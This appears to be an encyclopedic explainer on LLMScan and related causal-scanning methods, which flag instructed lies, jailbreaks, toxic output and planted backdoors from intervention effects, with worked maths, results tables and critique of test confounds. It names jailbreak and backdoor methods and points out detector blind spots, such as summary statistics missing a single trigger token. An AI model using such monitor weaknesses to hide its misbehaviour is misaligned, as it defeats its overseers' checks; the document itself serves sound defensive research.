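# Causal Scanning of Large Language Models to Detect Misbehaviour

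## What does it mean to scan a language model for causes?

A causal scan examines a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, while it processes a prompt. The scan changes one part of the model's computation at a time, such as a single word of the prompt or a whole stage of processing, and records how much each change alters the result. A small classifier then uses these effects to estimate whether the model is about to misbehave, for instance by stating a falsehood or complying with a request that its developers trained it to refuse. The best-known scan is *LLMScan* (Zhang, Goh and colleagues, 2024), developed largely at Singapore Management University. It draws on research into the internal workings of language models and on the statistical theory of cause and effect.

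### From a prompt to the next word

A language model computes how probable each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far. If the prompt is "The nurse said that", the model first splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Here each word is one token. The model then replaces each token with an embedding, a long list of numbers learned for that token during training.

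Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) presents the transformer's computation as a series of additions. Each token position has a list of numbers, called the residual stream, which starts as the token's embedding. Each layer in turn adds its output to this list. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), which follows the common Llama design, has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per position.

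Every layer makes two updates. The first comes from its attention heads, which move information between positions. At the position of "that", a head assigns a weight to each position up to and including its own, with the weights summing to one, and adds a weighted mixture of information from those positions to the stream. A head that puts most of its weight on "nurse" therefore carries information about the nurse to the end of the prompt. The other update comes from the MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron), which works on each position separately. It expands the stream into a larger set of values, the neurons, applies a non-linear function to them and compresses the result back to the stream's size. Leaving out some rescaling steps, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the whole layer as

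h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ),

where h_ℓ is the residual stream after layer ℓ and h′_ℓ is the stream after the attention update alone. Researchers call all such values activations. They change with every prompt, whereas the model's parameters stay as training left them.

Information flows only from earlier positions to later ones, so only the last position draws on the entire prompt. After the final layer, the model multiplies the stream at that position by one more matrix to get a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which "she" received a probability of 22.4% after "The nurse said that", and "he" received 3.1%. That sevenfold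 ratio corresponds to a gap of about 2 between their logits. The model then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

Layers only add to the stream, so it is simple to interfere with one. If we delete both of layer 10's updates, layer 11 receives the stream exactly as it was after layer 9. This is called layer skipping, and it is one of the interventions LLMScan uses.

### The network as a causal model

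A structural causal model consists of variables set from outside, variables computed from other variables, a function for each computed variable, and a probability distribution over the outside variables. Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Neural Network Attributions* that an ordinary neural network already has this form. In a transformer, the prompt is set from outside, and the layers are the functions that compute the activations and logits from it. The causal graph is the program itself, so researchers don't have to infer it from data as epidemiologists do. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) caution in *The Hydra Effect* that this describes the network's own computation and does not mean that the network has learned to reason about causes in the world.

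Interventions are written with the do-operator, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The expression do(X = x) means replacing the function that normally determines X with the constant x, then recomputing everything downstream. This is different from selecting cases in which X happened to equal x. Prompts that activate a certain neuron differ from other prompts in many other ways, so comparing the two groups mixes the neuron's effect with the effects of those differences. Forcing the neuron to a value on the same prompt avoids this problem because everything upstream of the neuron stays the same.

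The standard measure of influence is the average causal effect:

ACE = E[y | do(x=1)] − E[y | do(x=0)].

Here x is the part under study (1 if present, 0 if absent), y is the outcome, and E is the average over a population, such as a set of prompts. Most quantities in a network are continuous, so Chattopadhyay and colleagues replace the second term with a baseline. Zhao, Li and Sun (2025), in *SoK*, apply the formula to language models at several scales by swapping a token for a neutral one or setting a neuron to zero. They use a safety classifier's verdict as y, so a token's effect on any one prompt is either 0 or 1, whereas with a logit as y it could be any number.

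The choice of outcome affects how large a change appears. When Vig and colleagues changed "nurse" to "man" in the example prompt, the probability of "he" rose to 31.5% and that of "she" fell to 2.4%. The ratio of "he" to "she" rose more than ninetyfold, from 0.14 to 13.1, while the logit of "he" minus that of "she" rose by about 4.6.

A scan of a single prompt measures what Chattopadhyay and colleagues call an individual causal effect, which is the outcome with the intervention minus the outcome without it on one input. The formula that papers on scanning usually cite is instead an average. Running a network twice is enough to measure an individual effect, whereas in medicine nobody can observe one, because a patient either takes the drug or does not. But the effect of changing one value depends on the network's other values for that prompt. If y is the product of a and b, and b is zero for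 this prompt, then changing a does nothing to y, even if a has a large effect on other prompts.

### Total, ablation and indirect effects

The literature uses several kinds of effect whose names are easy to confuse. Vig and colleagues explain the idea behind them with an example from Pearl. A drug acts on a disease but also causes headaches, so patients take aspirin, which affects the disease too. The drug therefore affects the disease both directly and through the aspirin. In a language model, the change to the prompt corresponds to the drug, and an internal component corresponds to the aspirin.

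Suppose a network has one component. Let x be 1 if the prompt contains an instruction to lie and 0 otherwise. The component computes z = 1 + 2x, and the logit of a false answer is y = x + 3z.

| Run | x | z | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Prompt with the instruction | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Instruction present, component set to zero | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Plain prompt, component value copied from the instructed run | 0 | 3 | 9 |
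| Instruction present, component held at its plain value | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The total effect of the instruction is 10 − 3 = 7. Its indirect effect, the part that passes through the component, is 9 − 3 = 6, and its direct effect is 4 − 3 = 1. These two effects add up to the total here because the toy network is linear. *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (2023) describes the average causal effect in general as such a sum. In a real network, the two effects may not add up to the total. Vig and colleagues found that they roughly did for gender bias in GPT-2, and called this surprising in a non-linear model.

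Removing the component changes the output by 10 − 1 = 9, which is the ablation effect. This is larger than the total effect of the instruction because removal also eliminates what the component contributes on every prompt, with or without the instruction. McGrath and colleagues show that an ablation effect is the total effect of the component on the output, so the term "total effect" is unclear unless the cause is specified.

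*Causality Analysis for Evaluating the Security of Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and Sun, 2023), a forerunner of LLMScan, skips layers, compares the logits before and after, and calls the average result an "indirect effect". By the definitions above, it is an ablation effect. A large value for a layer shows that the output depends on that layer for this prompt, but not that the layer transmits the instruction to lie. Comparing prompts can bring the measurement closer to the indirect effect. In the toy network, the ablation effect is 9 with the instruction and 3 without it, and the difference of 6 equals the indirect effect. That equality also depends on linearity, and in real transformers later layers sometimes compensate for a missing one.

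Activation patching means copying a value from one run into another, as in the fourth row of the table. Barez and colleagues use removal to test whether a component is necessary for a behaviour, and patching to test whether it is sufficient to produce that behaviour.

### Reading and intervening

Reading activations without changing them takes less compute than intervening on them. Researchers often do this with a probe, a small and often linear classifier trained to predict some property, such as whether a statement is true, from the activations of a single run. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

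*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that when a model gave the wrong answer, a probe on the final layer still identified the right one with an accuracy of 0.739, 37 times the rate expected by chance. The correct answer was in the residual stream but did not determine the output.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested the same gap by intervention. They studied a truthfulness probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google model that they had instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. Using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many separate features, they ranked features by how closely each aligned with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. Only 12 of the top 100 features appeared on both lists. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both flipped 13% of the answers.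 Removing 16 that ranked high for the probe alone flipped 6%, compared with 1% for random features, but changed the probe's reading about five times as much as removing the shared features did. Anyone watching only the probe would therefore have been wrong about which removal changed more answers. Nearly all the flips went from "True" to "False" regardless of the facts, so they did not make the model honest.

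Activations can also affect a model's output even when probes recover little relevant information from them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that, in image models that count objects, patching certain middle-layer activations changed the predicted count even though probes recovered little count information there. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) describes a common approach in which researchers use probes to shortlist components and then test them with interventions.

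This doesn't establish which approach detects misbehaviour better. A detector only has to predict misbehaviour, and a reliable symptom can do that even if it doesn't cause the misbehaviour. A causal scan also relies partly on correlation. Its interventions measure causal effects, but its final classifier learns only which patterns of effects tend to accompany misbehaviour.

### The misbehaviours and the scores

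Tests of causal scans usually cover four kinds of misbehaviour, and Zhang and colleagues deliberately provoked each one. An instructed lie is an untruthful answer to a question that the model answers correctly when asked plainly. The team asked factual questions, such as who developed Windows 95, with and without an instruction to answer falsely. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a safety-trained model comply with a request it would normally refuse. The team used three published attack methods and compared the resulting prompts with plain harmful requests. Toxic output consists of insults and abuse. To obtain it, the team asked for toxic remarks about everyday social situations and used Perspective API, an automated rating service, to label the responses. A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants during training and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.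 The team used five planting methods and compared the same instructions with and without the trigger.

In these comparisons, the two classes generally differ in the wording of the prompt as well as in the response. The wording is a possible confound, because a detector could score well by detecting it instead of the misbehaviour.

Detectors normally output a score between 0 and 1, and the quality of those scores can look very different depending on the measure. Suppose a detector has scored 1,000 prompts, of which 100 led to misbehaviour:

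| Detector's score | Misbehaving | Normal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | 60 | 9 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 20 | 36 |
| Below 0.5 | 20 | 855 |

With a warning threshold of 0.5, the detector catches 80 of the 100 misbehaving cases, a detection rate of 80% (also called recall or true-positive rate). It also flags 45 of the 900 normal cases, a false-positive rate of 5%. Precision, the share of warnings that are correct, is 80 out of 125, or 64%. The F1 score combines precision P and detection rate R as 2PR/(P + R), which gives 0.71. Accuracy, the share of all prompts classified correctly, is 93.5%, but a detector that never raised a warning would reach 90%. Raising the threshold to 0.8 lowers the detection rate to 60% and the false-positive rate to 1%, and raises precision to 87%. An operator would certainly notice these changes, but F1 is still 0.71.

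AUC, the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false-positive rate, does not require choosing a threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen misbehaving case scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, with ties counting half. If scores in the same band count as ties, the misbehaving case scores higher in 70,560 of the table's 90,000 pairs and ties in 18,360, for an AUC of 0.89. Random scores would give an AUC of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. Even with a perfect ranking, a poorly placed threshold can misclassify cases. On a toxicity test with the model Llama-2-7B, Zhang and colleagues report an AUC of 1.00 but an accuracy of 0.95 at a threshold of 0.5.

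AUC, detection rate and false-positive rate do not depend on how common misbehaviour is, but precision does. If 100 of 100,000 prompts led to misbehaviour, the same detector, with its threshold at 0.5, would still catch 80 of them but would also raise 4,995 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its warnings would be correct.

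## How does a causal scan turn a prompt into a warning?

Zhang and colleagues presented LLMScan at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2025, but they built it largely from older parts.

### Origins in causal tracing and Casper

One precursor of the causal scan is causal tracing, which finds where a model recalls a fact. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, based it on the mediation analysis that Vig and colleagues had applied to language models. They ran prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" in three ways. In the clean run, the model answered "Seattle". In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the embeddings of the subject, the Space Needle, and the model usually no longer gave the right answer. In the third run, they kept the noise but restored the residual stream at a single position and layer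 to its value from the clean run.

The total effect of the corruption is the drop in the probability of "Seattle". The indirect effect of the restored state is how much of that probability it brings back. In GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the corruption lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 factual statements. Restoring the state at the subject's last token in layer 15 brought back 8.7 points.

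Causal tracing is slow because every combination of position and layer needs its own run. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, so a full trace of a ten-token prompt takes 480 restoration runs. The method also requires a known right answer and a way to stop the model from giving it, and nobody has these for an arbitrary user prompt.

Casper, the layer-skipping toolkit that Zhao and colleagues released in 2023, needs neither. It measures the effect of a layer as the average size of the change in the logits over m prompts:

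AIE(ℓ) = (1/m) Σ |N(x_i) − M_ℓ(x_i)|,

where N(x_i) stands for the normal model's logits on prompt x_i and M_ℓ(x_i) for the logits with layer ℓ skipped. AIE is short for "average indirect effect", the team's name for this ablation effect. Casper can also set single values in the residual stream to zero. The 2023 paper treats tokens as an easy extension, while CASPER's *Causality Analysis for LLMs*, the project's web page, lists them alongside layers and neurons.

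The team used Casper mainly to study models, for instance to look for layers that refusals depend on. To detect misbehaviour, LLMScan keeps the effects for each prompt separate, adds a scan of the tokens, and passes all the results to a classifier. Zhang and colleagues call the full set of effects for one prompt a causal map.

This map contains much less information than a causal trace. For a 50-token prompt and a 32-layer model, a trace has 1,600 values, one for each token at each layer, while the map has 82, one for each token and one for each layer. The map can show that a certain word matters and that layer 12 matters, but not whether layer 12 matters because of what it does at that word.

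### Replacing each token

The token scan starts with a normal run, during which the program stores the attention weights of a few heads. It then swaps the first token for a hyphen at the embedding stage, runs the prompt again and stores the same weights. It does this for every token in turn. The prompt keeps its length throughout, so the weights from different runs line up. The causal effect of token i is

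CE(token i) = ‖AS − AS′_i‖,

where AS is the set of attention weights in the normal run and AS′_i is the same set after the hyphen has replaced token i. The bars stand for Euclidean distance: square each difference, add the squares and take the square root. If a head at one position spreads its attention over three tokens as (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) in the normal run and as (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) after the replacement, the distance is √(0.16 + 0.09 + 0.01), or about 0.51.

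LLMScan measures the first, middle and last heads in each of the first, middle and last layers, nine heads in total. In Llama-2-7B these are heads 0, 15 and 31 of layers 0, 15 and 31, counting from zero. The model has 32 layers of 32 heads, so the scan leaves out 1,015 of its 1,024 heads. (The paper's list of models gives 16 heads per layer, but then there would be no head 31.) Heads within a layer have no natural order, so choosing the "first, middle and last" is arbitrary. Zhang and colleagues justify the choice by saying it worked in their experiments.

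Three of the nine heads are in the first layer, where attention depends only on the tokens' embeddings and positions. No earlier layer has combined the words into a meaning, so changes in these three heads reflect the prompt's wording, which already differs between the two classes in most of the tests.

An attention distance measures a causal effect of the replacement, but the effect is on internal attention weights, and the formula does not include the model's answer. A head could move much of its weight from one comma to another without changing the next token. A token could also change the answer through the other 1,015 heads while barely affecting these nine.

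The team gives two main reasons for measuring attention anyway. One is sensitivity. Replacing a token typically moved the attention weights by a distance of 2 to 3, whereas logits generally changed by less than 0.2. But these numbers are in different units. The attention distance accumulates changes across many weights, and a logit difference may concern just one number. A classifier can also rescale its inputs, so their absolute size matters little. The values are useful if they differ more between normal and misbehaving cases than within each group.

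The other reason is that attention layers may hold the model's knowledge, including harmful knowledge. Zhang and colleagues cite the causal tracing paper for this claim, but it gives little support. Meng and colleagues found that MLP blocks had an average indirect effect of up to 6.6 percentage points at the last token of the subject, where recall seemed to take place, compared with 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt, and the team concluded that it copies the recalled information there.

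A later design measures the output directly. In *SoK*, published in 2025, Zhao and colleagues replace each token with a padding token, which models normally use as filler, and record the change in the logits of the first output token. This puts token effects and layer effects in the same units. An LLMScan map uses different units for each, so a token and a layer both having a value of 2.5 doesn't mean they are equally important.

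Because the baseline is a hyphen, the scan measures the effect of having a token instead of a hyphen, which may differ from the effect of having it instead of nothing. A hyphen is a common token with its own meanings, and in an arithmetic question it could be taken for a minus sign.

### Skipping each layer

For the layer scan, the program restores the original prompt and skips one layer at a time. The causal effect is

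CE(layer ℓ) = logit_0 − logit_0^(−ℓ),

where logit_0 is the logit of the first output token in the normal run and logit_0^(−ℓ) is the logit with layer ℓ skipped. Unlike Casper's measure, this one keeps its sign. A positive value means that the layer was raising the logit, and a negative value means that it was lowering it.

Zhang and colleagues switch from attention to logits here because a skipped layer has no attention weights to compare. This is a problem only when the scan uses heads in the skipped layer. Skipping layer 15 removes three of the nine heads, but skipping layer 10 removes none.

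The formula does not specify which of Llama-2's 32,000 logits to use. Suppose "Rome" has a logit of 12 and "Paris" a logit of 9 in the normal run, and skipping a layer changes them to 7 and 10. The effect is 12 − 7 = 5 if we follow the token that the model originally chose, but 12 − 10 = 2 if we compare the highest logit in each run. The two versions would give the detector different inputs, so anyone reproducing the method has to choose one.

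Another drawback of using a single logit is that it can change when the model's output probabilities do not. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 3 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. If skipping a layer did this, the formula would still give an effect of −3. Measuring the difference between two tokens' logits, as in the earlier example of "he" and "she", avoids the problem but requires someone to choose the tokens in advance.

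Casper could not skip the first layer, because the embedding stage before it does not supply the attention mask and position numbers that the shortcut requires. LLMScan's definition covers every layer, but Zhang and colleagues describe Llama-2-7B as having 31 layers in their discussion of running time, when it has 32. LLMScan may therefore have inherited Casper's omission of the first layer.

### From effects to a probability

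A standard neural network needs a fixed number of inputs. A given model always has the same number of layers, and so of layer effects, but the number of token effects varies with the length of the prompt. LLMScan therefore replaces the token effects with their mean, standard deviation, range, skewness and kurtosis.

Skewness and kurtosis are both calculated from each value's difference from the mean, divided by the standard deviation. Skewness is the average of the cubes of these results, and it is positive when the values have a long tail on the high side. Kurtosis is the average of their fourth powers, and it is large when a few values are far from the rest. Casper had already used kurtosis, but on layer effects, to measure how much a few layers dominated the others.

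Take a prompt of four tokens whose attention distances are 2.0, 2.2, 2.4 and 3.4. The mean is 2.5, the range is 1.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.54 (dividing by four, as for a whole population). The skewness is about 0.92, because the last token is well above the others, and the kurtosis is about 2.2. Now suppose that the model has four layers, and that two prompts happen to share these token statistics but have different layer effects:

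| Prompt | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peaked | 0.2 | 4.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 4.6 |
| Flat | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 4.6 |

The detector receives nine inputs for each prompt, five from the tokens and four from the layers. Because each layer's effect is a separate input, the detector can distinguish the two prompts even though their layer effects have the same total and therefore the same average.

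The detector is a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), the same general type of network as the MLP blocks inside a transformer but far smaller. It learns from causal maps that already have labels, such as maps for truthful and untruthful answers, and training adjusts its weights until its outputs match the labels as well as possible. The language model itself stays unchanged. Imagine that training on our toy model has produced the simplest possible rule:

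probability of a lie = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), with z = 2 − (effect of layer 2).

The peaked prompt has z = −2 and a probability of 0.12. The flat prompt has z = 0.9 and a probability of 0.71. With a warning threshold of 0.5, only the flat prompt triggers a warning. A real detector combines many such units and uses every input, so its rule is usually much harder to read.

The ICML paper gives two accounts of how the method combines token and layer information. In the main account, they form one input, which would have 37 numbers for a 32-layer model. In the appendix, Zhang and colleagues describe two classifiers, one for tokens and one for layers, and average the logarithms of their probabilities. The appendix is more specific, and the results section also refers to "both classifiers", so the team probably tested the two-classifier version.

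The difference can affect the verdict. A joint network could learn that an unusual token pattern is suspicious only when the layer effects are flat, which two separate classifiers cannot learn. When logarithms are averaged, the verdict can also depend on whether the resulting probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, which the appendix does not mention. For example, if the token classifier gives a probability of misbehaviour of 0.9 and the layer classifier gives 0.2, averaging the logarithms gives √(0.9 × 0.2), or 0.42, which is below the threshold. The same calculation for normal behaviour gives √(0.1 × 0.8), or 0.28. These add up to 0.71, and rescaling them raises the probability of misbehaviour to 0.60, so the detector issues a warning.

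### What the five statistics leave out

The statistics for 2.0, 2.2, 2.4 and 3.4 would be identical if the 3.4 belonged to the first token instead of the last. A detector that uses them cannot learn that influence at the end of a prompt is suspicious, or that two adjacent influential tokens are. It also has no information about which words were influential, though an investigator can still look up the most influential token in the original causal map.

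This could matter most when a single token decides the outcome, as with a backdoor trigger. Zhao and colleagues, who use the same five statistics in *SoK*, suggest that summaries of prompts of varying length may miss such changes. If one token's effect in a 50-token prompt rises by 1.0 and becomes the largest, the mean rises by only 0.02. The range and kurtosis may change more, but they would change in much the same way for an ordinary word that happened to be important.

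The five statistics also depend partly on the prompt's length, even though their number is fixed. If every token in a prompt has the same effect except one, which has a larger effect, the kurtosis is n − 2 + 1/(n − 1), where n is the number of tokens. This gives 8.1 for 10 tokens and 48 for 50, however large the exceptional effect is. Real prompts are less regular, but the range also tends to grow with the number of tokens. If prompts that elicit misbehaviour are systematically longer than normal ones, as when an instruction to lie is added to a question, a detector can pick up some of that difference even if it isn't given the length.

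A token's position may also influence its measured effect indirectly. A token can affect attention only at its own position and later ones. The formula does not specify whether the distance covers the attention weights at every position. If it does, replacing the first of 50 tokens can change the weights at 49 positions (the first position can attend only to itself), while replacing the last can change them at only one. Early tokens would then tend to have larger effects simply because more of the prompt comes after them.

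### Rome and Paris

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the causal map with the question "What is the capital of the Roman Republic?" The model answered "Rome" when they asked plainly and "Paris" when they told it to lie. They drew each map as a heatmap, with one part for the tokens and one for the layers. A few layers have large effects in the map for the truthful answer, while the effects in the map for the lie are fairly even and high across many more layers. An earlier version of the paper made the same contrast with Llama-2-7B and the question of who developed Windows 95, where the truthful answer was "Microsoft Corporation" and the lie was "Bill Gates".

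The team has offered two explanations for the flatter pattern. One is that many layers contribute contextual details that make the lie more credible. The other is that the model is in a more passive mode, in which it avoids knowledge related to the truth. These explanations are nearly opposite, since the first implies extra work and the second implies less. A causal map cannot show which is right because it measures how much the output depends on a layer, not what the layer contributes.

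The two cases also differ in more than the truthfulness of the answer. The prompt for the lie has an extra instruction, so its token map is longer. If the scan follows the logit of the token that the model chose, one map shows what supports "Rome" and the other what supports "Paris", so some of the contrast could come from the different words. A stricter comparison would measure the same token's logit in both maps, or include a prompt with an equally long but harmless instruction.

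Misbehaviour does not always produce a flat map. Zhang and colleagues found sharp peaks for lies, too, in Llama-3.1, and suggest that this more capable model may draw on relevant knowledge when it makes up an answer. In their jailbreak comparison, layer effects varied more when the model complied than when it refused. With an active backdoor, most layer effects fell within a narrow band. LLMScan trains a separate detector for each type of misbehaviour, so it does not rely on any one of these shapes. The procedure for producing maps is general, but the detectors must learn which maps are suspicious from labelled examples. Someone must therefore first collect instances of the misbehaviour in the model they want to monitor.

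### Counting the runs

A scan takes one normal run, one run per token and one run per layer. For a prompt of 50 tokens and a model of 32 layers, this comes to 1 + 50 + 32 = 83 runs. If the program cannot skip the first layer, the total is 82. Each run processes the prompt but generates only one token, so 83 runs take much less time than writing 83 answers. In the team's measurements, a scan took roughly as long as one complete answer.

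The number of layer runs stays the same however long the prompt is, but the number of token runs grows with its length. A 2,000-token document would require 2,033 runs, each slower than a run on a shorter prompt because there is more text to process. Doubling the prompt's length doubles the number of token runs and at least doubles the computation in each, so the token scan needs at least four times as much computation.

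The runs do not depend on each other's results, so a system with enough hardware can perform them at the same time. It can also reuse stored results. Skipping layer 20 does not affect layers 1 to 19, so the system needs to recompute only layers 21 to 32. Across a scan of all 32 layers, this halves the number of layer calculations from 992 to 496. Similarly, replacing the fortieth token does not change the results at the first 39 positions.

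LLMScan does not test finer parts of the model because that would take too many runs. The residual stream in Llama-2-7B has 4,096 values per position, so setting each one to zero after each of the 32 layers would take 131,072 runs for a single prompt. Zhang and colleagues add that individual neurons generally have minimal impact on the response.

### A verdict before the answer

The scan finishes by the time the model has produced the first token of its response, so an operator can stop a harmful answer before a user sees any of it. In their plain-language summary for the conference, Zhang and colleagues describe models that people could monitor and correct in real time. LLMScan supplies the warning, and the operator decides what to do, for instance block the response or send it to a reviewer.

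The detector also has to predict misbehaviour, because there is no answer yet to check for errors or harm. How much the first token reveals depends on the misbehaviour. When Zhao and colleagues gave Llama-2-13B harmful requests, refusals began with "I cannot" and successful attacks produced answers beginning with "Sure", so the logit of the first token was closely related to the outcome. But a lie may begin with the same words as the truth, such as "The capital". The layer scan then measures effects on the word "The", not on the false part of the answer. Its results can still help a classifier, since an instruction to lie may alter the computation from the start.

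Misbehaviour that depends on a later step is even harder to predict. For example, a model might begin a long answer correctly and then invent a source in the fourth paragraph. An operator could repeat the scan as the answer grows, treating the text so far as part of the prompt. But each repetition requires a complete set of runs, and maps of later tokens would be a different kind of input for a detector trained on maps of the first token.

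Random sampling also limits the prediction. Zhang and colleagues define the model as always choosing the most probable token, so a given prompt always produces the same response. Many chatbots instead draw tokens at random according to their probabilities. If a prompt leads to a toxic answer half the time, the scan still produces only one causal map for it, so even a perfect detector could at best give that map a 0.5 probability of toxicity.

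## How accurate is the scan, and what did its tests measure?

Zhang and colleagues tested LLMScan on four open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters: Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They used five sets of questions for instructed lies, three jailbreak methods, one source of toxic remarks and five ways of planting a backdoor. Running these 14 conditions on each model made 56 tests. For each test, they trained a new detector on 70% of the prompts and tried it on the remaining 30%. The average AUC was 0.98, and the average accuracy was 0.95 with a warning threshold of 0.5.

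| Misbehaviour | Tests | Mean AUC | Lowest AUC | Mean accuracy | Lowest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | 20 | 0.985 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Jailbreaks | 12 | 0.995 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Toxic output | 4 | 0.993 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Backdoors | 20 | 0.974 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

The scan's weakest results for lies were on MathQA, a set of arithmetic word problems, where it classified only 83% of cases correctly for Llama-2-7B. The hardest backdoor to detect was MTBA, which plants several alternative triggers in one model; the scan's AUC there ranged from 0.93 to 0.96. In a separate test on lies over several rounds of conversation, AUC was between 0.95 and 1.00.

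### Comparison with other detectors

The paper reports only accuracy for the competing methods, so the fair comparison is with the scan's accuracy, not its higher AUC. In detecting lies, the scan's accuracy averaged 0.94. One of the two competing methods, which averaged 0.75, asks the model a fixed set of unrelated questions after its answer, on the theory that a model that has just lied will respond to them differently. The other, TTPD, looks for signs of truthfulness in the model's activations and averaged 0.91.

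TTPD scored 0.98 on MathQA with Llama-2-7B, much better than the scan, which had its weakest result there. The activations therefore contained the information needed to recognise those lies, but the causal map or its classifier did not capture all of it. Across all five question sets, TTPD averaged 0.97 on this model and the scan averaged 0.94. Zhang and colleagues report that the scan was ahead on Llama-2-7B and Mistral combined, by 0.94 to 0.92, but the figures in their table average 0.933 for the scan and 0.936 for TTPD.

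The jailbreak and toxicity tests compared the scan with RepE (representation engineering), which also reads activations. RepE matched or beat the scan in 8 of the 12 jailbreak tests, including all four that used PAP, a method that rewrites harmful requests as persuasive appeals. The scan had the higher average accuracy, 0.98 to 0.95, because RepE did badly in a few cases, such as Llama-3.1 with AutoDAN, which generates jailbreaks automatically. RepE's accuracy there was 0.70.

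Llama-3.1 accounts for nearly all of the scan's lead over the two activation readers, TTPD and RepE. Without that model, the scan averages 0.95 on lies and TTPD 0.94, while the scan and RepE both average 0.98 on jailbreaks. On Llama-3.1 alone, the scan leads TTPD by 0.93 to 0.82 on lies and RepE by 0.98 to 0.86 on jailbreaks. The scan may work better on this newer model, or TTPD and RepE may have needed different settings for it, such as different layers.

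The largest reported gap is on backdoors, where the scan averaged 0.93 and the rival, ONION, averaged 0.44. These two numbers measure different things. ONION tries to delete the trigger from a prompt before the model reads it, and Zhang and colleagues scored it by the share of triggered prompts on which the attack failed. For example, ONION might remove the trigger from 90 of 100 prompts, but the model might still comply with 50 of those 90 harmful requests, as well as the 10 that keep their triggers. ONION's "accuracy" would then be 0.40, although it removed 90% of the triggers. This is a realistic worry, since the team notes that ONION may delete words that would have led the model to refuse.

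The score also leaves out normal prompts, so a filter that blocked every prompt would get a perfect 1.00. A detector that flagged every prompt would get only 0.50 on a balanced test. ONION's 0.44 is therefore weak evidence about whether the scan is a better detector. *LoRAScan* (2026), a later study of backdoor detection, uses separate measures for the two kinds of defence. It scores detectors on the share of triggered prompts they reject and the share of clean prompts they let through. For defences that change the model's output, it reports how often the backdoor still works.

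### Tokens against layers

Zhang and colleagues also trained detectors on token effects alone and on layer effects alone. The layer detector did better in 37 of the 56 tests, the token detector did better in 13, and they tied in 6. The paper's text gives 39 out of 52, which fits the number of tests in an earlier version that had four tests of biased answers in place of the five backdoors. Averaged by task, the layer detector scored 0.92 on lies (against 0.85 for the token detector), 0.96 on jailbreaks (against 0.95), 0.96 on toxicity (against 0.76) and 0.90 on backdoors (against 0.81).

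Combining the layer and token classifiers usually helped, but not always. On MathQA with Llama-3.1, the layer classifier scored 0.99 alone, while the combined detector had an accuracy of 0.88 and an AUC of 0.92. Averaging in the token classifier, which scored 0.71, seems to have made the verdicts worse.

The backdoor results show what the token detector may be responding to. In the paper's examples, the five attacks add different amounts of text to the prompt:

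| Backdoor | Words added | Tokens alone | Layers alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 1 | 0.67–0.70 | 0.87–0.96 |
| MTBA | 1 | 0.64–0.73 | 0.85–0.88 |
| VPI | 2 | 0.80–0.86 | 0.84–0.94 |
| Sleeper | 3 | 0.87–0.98 | 0.82–0.95 |
| CTBA | 3 | 0.92–0.96 | 0.83–0.94 |

The token detector does better on attacks that add more words. We would expect this because the five summary statistics vary with a prompt's length and can miss a single unusual token. Layer effects show no such trend, although five attacks are too few to be sure.

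The token detector did best on GCG, a jailbreak method that attaches a string of near-gibberish to a request. The detector scored between 0.95 and 1.00 and beat the layer detector on all four models. Such unusual text probably disturbs attention whether or not the jailbreak works. In their later comparison of detectors, Zhao and colleagues measured token effects on logits instead of attention, and the scores on GCG were only 0.43 to 0.60.

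The token detector's other weak point was toxicity, where it scored 0.61, 0.74 and 0.67 on the three Llama models. Zhang and colleagues suggest that toxic responses are more embedded in the model's parameters and so harder to detect from the tokens. A simpler explanation is that the normal and toxic prompts, which differ by a single word in their example of this test, are too similar for token statistics to separate them well. Neither explanation accounts for the token detector's score of 1.00 on Mistral.

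### What the prompt gives away

The appendix of the ICML paper shows exactly how the prompts in the two classes differ. In every test, a simple rule could exploit the difference:

| Misbehaviour | Normal prompt | Misbehaving prompt | Rule that reads only the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed lie | A question | A question preceded by an instruction to answer falsely | Warn unless the first word is "Question" |
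| Jailbreak | A plain harmful request | A request that an attack method has rewritten or extended | Warn if the prompt is long or oddly worded |
| Toxic output | A request for a remark about a situation | A request for a toxic remark about a situation | Warn if the prompt contains "toxic" |
| Backdoor | An instruction | The same instruction with the trigger | Warn if the prompt contains a trigger word |

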